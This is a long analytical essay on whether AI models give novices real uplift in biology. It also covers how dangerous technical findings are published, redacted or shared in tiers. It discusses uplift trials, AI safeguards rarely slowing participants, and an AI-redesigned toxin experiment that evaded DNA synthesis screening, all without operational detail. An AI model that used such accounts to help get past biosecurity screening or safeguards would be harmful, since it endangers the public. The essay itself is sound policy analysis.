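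Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI access could therefore reduce the success rate or more than double it, but they put the probability that it helps at all at 86 per cent. Participants with AI models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

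Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can replace a visit for passing on what Collins calls ostensive knowledge, which someone has to show rather than describe. From week two to week eight, people who had AI models came to think them less helpful, while people without them grew more confident that the models would have helped.

The internet group's success at growing cells matters as much for the theory of tacit knowledge as the comparison with AI does. Biologists traditionally learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and judge their health by eye. More than half of these novices learned these skills well enough in eight weeks with no mentor and no AI model. Like the Glasgow physicists, they had a well-equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but there are far more public demonstrations of cell culture than of hanging sapphire crystals.

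Experts and forecasters had overestimated both what novices could do without AI and how much the models would add. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. On average, respondents forecast that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence.

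Earlier laboratory trials were too small to support strong conclusions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares published studies, lists one by Anthropic that had eight participants and showed no evidence of uplift, and another with ten participants in which the AI group did somewhat better.

### The same questions at a computer

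In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial in which novices worked only at computers. The 57 participants attempted questions and programming tasks from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They could use several models and compare the answers.

In one part of the trial, ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between having AI models and having only the internet, so each person's results with AI could be compared with their own results without it. In the other part, another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming skills did the longer computing tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI models.

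Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. These figures are odds ratios, so accuracy itself rose by less, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is still a large effect. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with AI models, which is above the virologists' average. Novices with AI models also beat the expert average on two of the three other tests with an expert score, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

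Results from one task set suggest that the models were helping people find the right document. For a long virology design problem, the researchers gave everyone the published paper on which the problem was based. The AI group scored 53 per cent and the internet group 58 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. If finding the right document is much of the work, a model that finds it saves a lot of time, but it helps much less when the reader already has the document. This evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

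The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49 per cent and novices using models scored 25 per cent. So the novices either failed to get the models' best answers or changed good answers to bad ones.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly slowed anyone down, because 89.6 per cent of participants with AI models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. But participants could have met refusals without mentioning them, and the tasks came from tests rather than from plans for an attack.

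### Why the two trials disagree

Model age does not explain the difference, because both trials mostly used the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers expressed their results. The laboratory estimate of 1.4 is a ratio of success rates, while the computer estimate of 4.16 is a ratio of odds. In the laboratory, AI access multiplied the odds of successfully growing cells by about 1.8, which is closer to 4.16 but still much smaller.

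A larger part probably comes from the work itself. A correct written answer completes a task at a computer, but a participant in the laboratory must still carry out the instructions carefully by hand, often over several days, and one contaminated dish can ruin a week of work. The internet group in the laboratory also had videos, which are a good substitute for much of the advice a model can provide about manual work. Someone searching the internet for the answer to an unpublished question has no equally good substitute.

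Novices are also poor judges of a model's answers. An expert who reads a wrong answer may notice the mistake or know what to ask next, but a novice may act on it. In the computer trial, 83 per cent of participants with AI models tried to check the models' answers, yet when they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and deferring made sense because the models were more accurate than the participants. Deferring would have been unwise when assembling DNA in the laboratory, where the models were often wrong and mistakes took days to discover.

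Finally, the laboratory trial could easily have missed a real effect on the core sequence. Its designers expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Since only 6.6 per cent of the internet group did, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate to about 12 per cent. The result, four finishers in one group and five in the other, is therefore weak evidence about moderate effects, though it makes a very large one unlikely.

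Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, advise against comparing such estimates directly. They recommend measuring separately how much AI helps people to find information, plan an experiment, diagnose a fault, do the physical work and recover from failure. This would be more informative than a single figure for uplift, because a model could be excellent at diagnosis but nearly useless to someone who cannot pipette accurately.

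Together, the two trials suggest that mid-2025 models were already good at supplying knowledge that people can put into words, but much worse at giving a novice the skill to use it. They support Brent and McKelvey's view that models have a lot of expert knowledge, but not the further conclusion that models can enable a novice to do the work.

### Newer models, pictures and robots

Laboratory trials go out of date quickly. Four new leading models appeared while the Active Site trial was running, as one of its senior authors wrote in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The post proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. This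 approach works only for models that a company can restrict after release. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards on its own service but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

Later models score higher, which gives some reason to expect larger effects. The best model in early 2025 got 43.8 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Astra got 55.8 per cent. But the 2025 models already outscored most experts on that test, and novices who used them in the laboratory gained little. A further 12 points on the same kind of question may not improve laboratory work much. The gain could be larger if newer models make fewer mistakes in choosing DNA sequences and materials, because those mistakes held back the participants in 2025.

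Trials with 2026 models have begun. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Beam or a competing model, Kimi K3. Specialists graded the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection acknowledges that the trial therefore does not measure tacit knowledge, laboratory skill or whether the plans would work, and says its laboratory trials are at an early stage. Until laboratory trials produce results, claims about what 2026 models add in the laboratory remain extrapolations from older models or written tests.

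In principle, models that interpret pictures could supply some ostensive knowledge. An experimenter in Glasgow could tell from the band of grease on a sapphire crystal that there was probably too little, and a novice could photograph the band and ask a model whether there is enough. In the Active Site trial in 2025, sixty per cent of the AI group uploaded at least one picture, but people who uploaded more were no more successful at growing cells. This is not strong evidence against pictures, because the people who were struggling may have uploaded the most. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may need a different kind of help, such as augmented reality, which could show instructions over the user's view of the bench.

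Laboratory robots avoid the need for manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out a series of steps, on biology tasks that also need programming. The leading agents matched or exceeded human experts. In a real laboratory, a program written by an OpenAI model successfully directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, which combines AI agents with a two-armed robot and grows cells about as well as a person working by hand.

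As with the PCR machine, the user can get the result without acquiring the skill. But in these demonstrations, somebody skilled had already set up and maintained the robots, and the experiments were ones the robots could perform. A person working alone would need to buy and run such equipment, or hire a company that might ask what the work was for. Robots could therefore help a well-equipped organisation long before they help an individual. Chan and colleagues expect a similar pattern for AI assistance in general, because a state gains proportionally less from it than a beginner does but can do more with a small improvement.

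### Putting experts' know-how into words

In all these studies, the models draw on what they learned in training. A model may also be able to extract know-how from a record of what experts do, including know-how the experts never managed to explain.

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics tutoring. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a set of 320 conversations in which a primary-school pupil makes a mistake, along with the replies of a novice tutor and an expert teacher. They asked the model to describe, step by step, how the experts decided what to say. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that other researchers had drawn up by interviewing four expert tutors.

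They then recruited people with no experience of teaching mathematics and showed each one version of the guidance, or none. Each of the 456 participants in the final sample replied to five pupils' mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were. Without guidance, novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. The guide based on interviews reduced the gap to 0.43 points, and the guide the model had drawn from the conversations closed it to within the margin of error.

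When the model wrote a guide without the conversations that showed the experts at work, novices did about as well as they did with the guide from the interviews. So the advantage came from the record of what the experts did, not from the model's general knowledge of teaching. This fits Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell, and it suggests that someone else may be able to put some of an expert's tacit knowledge into words.

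The result is less impressive in detail. The improvement over the interview guide was mainly in how caring the replies seemed. Novices earned higher marks for following the advice in the model's guide to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. An AI model did the scoring, and in another part of the study it gave some AI-written replies higher marks than those of the expert teachers. This may mean that the replies were better, or that models give higher marks to a particular style. Experienced tutors rated a sample of the replies as a check, but nobody measured whether any pupil learned more.

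Tutoring also suits the method unusually well because everything the expert does appears in the text. A transcript from the sapphire laboratory would not have recorded how much grease was on the thread or whose nose the thread had touched. The method should work best where experts record their work in detail, as people do when they write code, mark a model's answers or decide which flagged requests to block. If an organisation restricts access to its manuals but lets many employees read its work logs, the logs may reveal more than the manuals would.

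### What a general description now gives away

Specialists who share a general idea but withhold the details rely on most readers being unable to work them out. AI models weaken this protection more for some details than for others.

Suppose a general description omits ten details, and a reader has a 70 per cent chance of working out each one without help. The chance of getting all ten is about 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰). If a model raises the chance for each detail to 90 per cent, the chance of getting all ten rises to about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). The figures are invented, and the calculation holds only if the details are independent, but the example shows how moderate help with many small problems can make the same description much more revealing.

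In this example, models also make withholding the ten details less effective. Publishing them would raise the reader's chance from 3 per cent to 100 per cent without a model, but from 35 per cent to 100 per cent with one. A detail that a model can readily supply is no longer worth much effort to protect, although the idea that leads a reader to look for it may still be worth protecting.

The opposite is true of details that a model cannot supply, such as unpublished measurements. In the earlier example of a weapons project, a leaked design raised a small group's chance of success from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. If a model could do enough of the skilled work to double the group's chance of having the people it needed, the same leak would raise its chance from 2 per cent to 4 per cent, an increase of two percentage points instead of one.

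A model can also give a user something like negative guidance. In the computer trial, AI access increased the share of responses in which participants corrected a major error by about 37 percentage points, with a wide interval of 6 to 67. France needed American weapons designers to cooperate to learn whether it was on the right track, whereas anyone can ask a model to criticise a plan. However, a safeguard may block the request, and the criticism may be wrong, as the DNA task showed.

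The laboratory trial suggests that in biology, a novice with a good description still has to learn most of the manual work. AI research involves much less manual work. An agent can write a program, run it and retry when it fails, without waiting days for cells to grow. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that SecureBio tested whether agents could rebuild biological AI models from the papers that described them. Across six tasks, a version of Astra trained not to refuse reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for OpenAI's previous leading model. In the early 1970s, by contrast, Collins found no laboratory that had built a TEA laser from papers alone. Six tasks is a small sample, but for this kind of software, the papers now seem to be enough for agents to reproduce much of the published performance.

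This changes what rivals can accomplish by sharing AI safety methods in general terms. If Chinese engineers heard only the idea behind an American misuse classifier, AI agents could help them write and test their own version. In Ding's terms, some complex safeguards may become simpler to share, because the recipient needs less help from their inventors. An attacker who read the same description would get the same help building a copy to practise on. The attacker would still lack the company's records of which requests get past its classifier, and those records become more valuable as the rest of the work gets easier.

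## When should a dangerous technical detail be published, redacted or withheld?

A company with records of which requests get past its classifier, or a researcher who finds a new way around a safeguard, has to decide what to share and with whom. Either can publish everything, publish the finding without the details that make it usable, or tell only a few people.

### What removing a detail can achieve

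Redaction works best against what Bostrom calls a data hazard, because an editor can often cut a number or a sequence and leave a paper still worth reading. It does little against an idea hazard, since the abstract usually states the idea. It may worsen an attention hazard, because the gap shows readers which part somebody thought dangerous.

Bostrom also describes a "template hazard", which includes the risk that a competitor will imitate a firm's processes or the way it organises its work. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that poor organisation helped cause several biological weapons programmes to fail, a candid history of how one programme got its departments to work together could help a later one.

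Any of these can make an opponent stronger, which Bostrom calls an "enemy hazard". He points out that our own research creates much of the information our enemies could use. If a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, inventing new generations faster may just speed up both sides. Similarly, a laboratory that develops new attacks on AI models to test its defences has to consider how long it can keep them secret, ideally before it develops them.

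A clumsy attempt to hide an idea can also suggest to an adversary that the idea is valuable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a bomb project.

### Whom does publication help more?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares how much publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps those who protect against misuse.

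Publishing a dangerous technical detail helps an attacker only if they can use it and would not have obtained it anyway. Whether they can use it depends largely on their tacit knowledge. The chance that publication helps a particular reader can be estimated by multiplying the chance that they lack the detail by the chance that they could use it. The people who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the detail but not to discover it.

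| Reader | Chance of already having the detail | Chance of being able to use it | Added chance of misuse if it is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0% | 2% | 2 points |
| Trained team | 10% | 60% | 54 points |
| State laboratory | 90% | 95% | 9.5 points |

Different parts of an AI publication help different people. A new insight helps skilled researchers who could not quite have reached it themselves, code helps people who could not have written it, and trained weights help those who could not afford the training. AI assistants probably shift these benefits towards less skilled readers, who can now do more with a paper.

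Researchers often justify publishing a dangerous detail by saying that somebody else will publish it soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reason because everyone in a field could give it. They want each researcher to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. That question is a good basis for a journal's policy, but it fits less well once another group has already published, since withholding a second copy protects almost nobody.

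How much publication helps defenders also depends on how many people will then work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. All three factors favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. For these reasons, and because attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, security researchers usually warn the software's maker first and publish later.

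Many other weaknesses have no such patch. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Owners could have fixed the weakness only by replacing the locks by hand, building by building, and giving up the convenience of a master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. Publishing a centrifuge design for making nuclear weapons helps only the attacker, because it does not help anyone build a better bunker.

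Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are especially hard to change. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People could stop trusting familiar voices, but that trust is useful. Software that detects fake voices might require monitoring everyone's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

The argument was partly a response to OpenAI, which in February 2019 held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that it would be used to produce fake news. Two master's students then built and released their own version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common before software flaws are disclosed. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that a delay helps with software because the maker uses it to write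 a patch, whereas there was no similar fix for people believing fake text. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear seems to have been exaggerated for that model, although the argument about patches does not depend on how dangerous GPT-2 was.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not measure this, and they deliberately excluded non-security benefits such as economic growth. AI safety findings also vary more than this conclusion suggests. A company can close a gap in its classifier for every user at once, much as it could fix a flaw in a website, but nobody can do that for a model that people have already downloaded. A trick that works on every company's models may exploit something basic about how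 they learn, in which case there may be no quick patch even for models that run on the companies' own computers.

### One mistaken judgement is enough

Suppose that ten groups independently discover the same dangerous detail, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. If each group has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With twenty groups, it is about 88 per cent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if every group cares only about the common good, because the group most optimistic about publication decides for all of them.

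Each of the ten groups would have to reduce its chance of error to about 1 per cent to bring the overall risk down to 10 per cent, assuming they err independently. Groups that read the same papers and consult the same advisers often make the same mistakes, which brings the overall risk closer to that of a single group.

A group can allow for the unilateralist's curse without contacting the others. It should ask what it would believe if it learned that everyone else had decided against publishing, because its own decision changes the outcome only in that case. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a lone researcher should publish whenever the estimated value of publishing is above zero. With four researchers, each should publish only if the estimate is above zero by at least the typical size of an error (one standard deviation).

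Groups that can talk to one another could vote or let an existing institution decide. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines. Voting on whether to disclose a dangerous detail is harder, because the voters may have to learn the detail first.

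The curse also applies to vetoes. If ten reviewers can each veto a paper, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmless one dangerous, they will block it 65 per cent of the time. Giving every committee member a veto is therefore a poor remedy. Majority voting is a better way to limit both harmful publication and needless blocking.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support deferring to the group. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues presumably disapproved of leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and many people now admire him for it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* discusses this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that scientists today have strong incentives to publish first. Ellsberg's example is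 a better argument for exposing what officials have done than for releasing a design. His colleagues had institutional reasons to keep quiet about a failing policy, so their silence was weak evidence against leaking. The silence of employees who know that their company's safeguards do not work could be weak evidence for the same reason.

### The hydrogen bomb article, 1979

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the mechanism together from unclassified sources and interviews. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the magazine's staff thought that secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that ending this secrecy was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa.

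The government sued, and in March a federal judge stopped publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country get the bomb sooner. Such a country would clearly be in the Goldilocks zone. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article that autumn.

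The court could restrain one publisher but not everyone who might work out the idea, as the unilateralist's curse would lead us to expect. Anyone who read about the lawsuit, including foreign weapons designers, could also infer that Morland was probably on the right track, which amounts to negative guidance. Nobody has publicly shown that the article helped a country build a hydrogen bomb, though a secret programme would be unlikely to disclose such help. The article offered no defence against the weapon. Any benefit was to public debate, which Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison does not include.

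### The bird flu papers, 2011–12

Ten years before the bird flu dispute, Australian researchers accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice, as NTI recounts. Their paper and one other alarmed security specialists, and in 2003 a group of journals agreed to screen submissions for information that was especially easy to misuse. The United States also set up an advisory board, the NSABB.

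In 2011 laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin identified genetic changes that could let H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals through the air, and submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the details that would let others repeat the work. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 preferred full publication. In March the board reviewed revised versions and supported publishing both, unanimously for the Wisconsin paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the Rotterdam one. The journals had published both papers in full by June.

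Redaction was difficult from the start. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that, under a 1985 presidential directive, the American government could either leave fundamental research open or classify it. Classifying work done in ordinary laboratories was impractical, and redaction was possible only through export controls. Nobody had a working system for giving the missing details to flu specialists who needed them, either. The Dutch government did use export rules, and required the Rotterdam group to get a licence before sending off its revised paper.

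Supporters of publication said the findings would help specialists recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Opponents feared the findings would serve as a blueprint for a weapon. No known attack followed, but such attacks are so rare that one could not reasonably expect to see the effect of a single paper. The clearest consequence was that debate shifted from whether to publish such results to whether to do the experiments at all. Flu researchers suspended them for about a year, and in 2014 the American government paused new funding for some of them. Deciding whether to do an experiment offers far more control than deciding whether to publish it, because several people have usually seen the result by the time the manuscript is finished.

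### The drug-discovery warning, 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, normally uses AI to find medicines. Before a conference in Switzerland on chemical and biological weapons, its scientists used the software to look for poisons instead. Overnight it generated 40,000 molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. These included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic. The scientists felt uneasy and decided not to narrow down the list or test any of the substances.

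The company's scientists published a warning in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, with co-authors who worked on weapons control, and briefed the White House science office. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, says they withheld operational detail. Nobody outside the company had to approve the original experiment, so the scientists discovered the ethical problem only after they had the list.

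Withholding the list dealt with the data hazard, but the warning could not work without spreading the idea. Software developers needed to hear the warning, and those skilled enough to act on the idea could probably have thought of it themselves. The researchers proposed screening users and offering such tools through a controlled online service. Hendrix reports in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* that they also wanted ethical training and an industry code of conduct.

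Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected that a list of predicted molecules is far from being a weapon, and that regulation would be premature until someone showed that the software made weapons easier to develop. Her objection weakens the case for new rules and makes publication look less dangerous. Testing the objection properly would require work that the company had rightly refused to do.

### The mirror life warning, 2024

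Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024), 38 scientists warned that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create one and that funders refuse to pay for such work. Some of them had long hoped to make mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

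The group published its evidence as well as its conclusion, in a technical report of about 300 pages. The best defence was never to create mirror bacteria, which required persuading only a few laboratories and funders to change their plans. That was a reason to publish the evidence, even though doing so might seem reckless by Shevlane and Dafoe's standards, because the scientists thought that no countermeasure could stop such bacteria once they had spread. Attackers also had little immediate use for the report, since the scientists estimated that creating a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require large investments.

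Much of the argument depends on that estimate. The report will still be available if the work becomes easy, and it will still draw attention to the possibility. The group tried to allow for this by recommending controls on some of the necessary components. Having 38 authors from different fields also offers some protection against one person's optimism, though anyone who thought publication unwise might have declined to sign.

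The warning started the discussion it called for. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes one meeting that drew more than 125 people. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from kz24.news, by 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers had also issued a warning, and RAND had proposed a strategy to prevent anyone from creating mirror life. The report adds that British science advisers were less certain of the danger, because mirrored molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Outsiders could raise that doubt because the evidence was public.

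### The case for openness

Without outside scrutiny, a secret assessment can be badly wrong for years. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* describes how American regulators licensed a plant for enriching uranium with lasers in 2012, although no government body had assessed whether the technology would help nuclear weapons spread. The only assessment by anyone who knew the process in detail came from GE Hitachi, the company that wanted the licence. It was unpublished and reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. The public has to place the same kind of trust in an AI company that keeps its safety tests secret.

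Publishing a weakness can also speed up defence, because the person who discovers it rarely knows everyone whose systems have it or who could repair it. If an AI company finds a flaw in a common safeguard and tells only the companies it is friendly with, its other competitors will keep using the flawed version, and attackers may find the flaw on their own.

Limiting the details to a chosen circle also raises a problem of fairness, because people outside it share the danger without getting a say or the means to protect themselves. Indonesia and other countries with human cases of bird flu had supplied virus samples to foreign laboratories, and under the redaction plan their scientists would have had to ask permission to learn what those laboratories had found. The people who choose the circle also tend to pick colleagues from rich countries and well-known institutions, who may share their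 blind spots.

Finally, secrecy has a poor record. Fuchs passed the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union, and two amateurs worked out how the hydrogen bomb works. Acton writes that Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all enrich uranium with centrifuges based on technology illicitly acquired from the European company Urenco. On this view, secrecy mainly hinders honest researchers, because determined states get the information anyway.

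### What cannot be taken back

The best answer to this case is that publication is irreversible, whereas authors can still publish a withheld finding later. Suppose, with invented values, that releasing a finding is equally likely to bring a benefit of 40 or a loss of 30. Publishing now is worth 5 on average. Suppose also that waiting six months would show which outcome to expect but reduce the benefit to 36. Authors who wait, and then publish only if the outcome is good, have an even chance of gaining 36 and otherwise lose nothing, so waiting is worth 18 on average. Waiting can therefore be better even when publishing immediately would do more good than harm on average.

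A six-month delay works only if somebody uses it to learn something or prepare a defence. Otherwise it just postpones the benefit. Withholding a result can also do permanent harm, as when people die of an infection that publication would have helped to prevent.

Secrecy has also worked better than its critics suggest. Acton counted only 14 states operating enrichment plants, decades after the technology was invented. Cost probably kept more countries out than secrecy did, since he estimates that developing the technology takes at least a few hundred million dollars even with stolen information. But even if a secret lasts only ten years, defenders have that time to prepare.

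People can often scrutinize work without seeing its most dangerous details. The mirror life group could invite criticism of its biology without building anything, and an AI company can publish how often its safeguard fails without printing the requests that defeat it. Readers then have to trust the count or whoever checked it. If companies can repair a flaw, publishing after a short delay gets most of the benefits of openness. The case for releasing the working details is much weaker when nobody can repair the flaw, even if there is a strong case for announcing that it exists.

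### Rules for AI findings

Current AI rules deal mostly with what developers must publish about their own models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly lets companies publish summaries that leave out anything that would undermine their safeguards.

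The Californian rule is sensible because it makes redactions visible and preserves the evidence in case they are later disputed. But the developer still makes the first decision about what to redact, and a company can easily mistake embarrassing information for dangerous information.

An independent researcher who discovers how to defeat a safeguard has less guidance. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks authors to describe their precautions when they release data or models with a high risk of misuse. That leaves most of the judgement to the authors, and the conference cannot stop them from posting the paper online. Since several groups often study the same models, the unilateralist's curse applies strongly. The researcher could follow the practice for software by reporting the flaw to the affected companies and agreeing on a publication date, provided the companies can fix it.

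A newer problem is that a dataset few people could interpret may teach a model a dangerous ability. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose securing data about pathogens for this reason. Some developers of biological models have left out data on viruses, but other people can add it afterwards if it is still online (Axios, *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). Jassi Pannu, who worked on both the pathogen data proposal and the mirror life warning, told Axios that legitimate researchers should still have access to the data. She published the evidence about mirror life openly but wants to restrict some of the data about existing viruses, which a model could learn from now.

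## How is sensitive detail shared with a limited group?

To share material with researchers but not the public, somebody has to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, look after the material and pay for the work. The best-documented example is a study of DNA screening led by Microsoft and published in *Science* in October 2025. The team used tiered access, releasing information in layers and opening the more hazardous layers only to vetted people.

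### Proteins that got past the screeners

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order for similarities to known toxins and germs. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to redesign a well-known protein toxin. The tools changed the sequence of the protein's building blocks while trying to preserve the shape that its effect depends on. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran thousands of the redesigned versions through their screening software, which failed to flag them.

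Nobody made the redesigned toxins. The team predicted their shapes by computer, so it did not know how many would actually be poisonous.

The team first had to decide whom to tell. One member, Jacob Beal, worked for RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software. The team reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be included. For people already in the room, Beal said, "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". This rule works well when the people who can fix a weakness could also have found it, but it would be too strict if the weakness were so obscure that they could not have reproduced it.

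The group worked in confidence for ten months. It extended the test to 72 proteins, and the makers of the screening software wrote patches and tried them on the redesigned sequences. In about July 2024, the group notified the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members include more than 40 companies and other organisations, and explained where to get the updated software. The specialists in the group could learn from one another how to attack and repair a screening system, while most consortium members needed only to install the update.

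Wittmann recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that the first patches took a week or two, but that the team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to put in the paper and how to release it. Some advisers wanted full disclosure so that other people could build defences, while some wanted to share nothing. When the team submitted a manuscript that left out sensitive details and explained why, the peer reviewers asked for some of those details.

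### Three tiers and a committee

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, now holds the withheld material. Its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, described three tiers of it on the podcast. One contains the redesigned protein sequences, which would save a malicious user from having to set up the AI tools. Another adds a record of whether the screening software flagged each sequence, which would help such a user much more. The last contains the code for the whole process.

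The authors sorted the material by asking what somebody might do with each item and whether publishing it would change the risk. This also led them to release more, and the *Science* paper contains much that they had left out of a preliminary version in December 2024. Alexanian says that even readers of the preliminary version found it more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology, many of which contained little data.

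Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, which includes a promise not to disclose it. Alexanian says that the committee looks for reasons to exclude people and that most applicants should get in. Applicants without a recognisable institution can explain why, and rejected applicants are told the committee's reasons and can respond.

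According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company gave IBBIS an endowment to store and distribute the material permanently, modelled on a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford. The arrangement allows material to be declassified once the risk has subsided, and includes a way to transfer the work to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Permanent funding is valuable because a researcher may want to check the results long after the original team has moved on. But few university laboratories with a hazardous dataset could afford an endowment, so somebody else would have to pay if journals came to expect this arrangement.

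The gatekeeper, IBBIS, is also not fully independent. Alexanian co-wrote the paper, and Horvitz and Wittmann's employer funds the programme. A critic who wanted the data in order to show that the patches were poor would be applying to an organisation with some stake in the paper. Nothing suggests that IBBIS would refuse such a critic, and its promise to give reasons would make an unfair refusal easier to expose. An outside body that heard appeals would protect critics better.

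Science Media Centre Spain published a more basic criticism from a scientist who had not worked on the study. The scientist argued that needing to hide the software so that nobody could develop countermeasures was further evidence that this kind of screening is weak. The criticism has some merit, since a screening method that works only while its opponents lack a particular program may not work for long. But the researchers had released the patches first, and they withheld the code partly because it would save an attacker work, as it would even if the patched software were very good.

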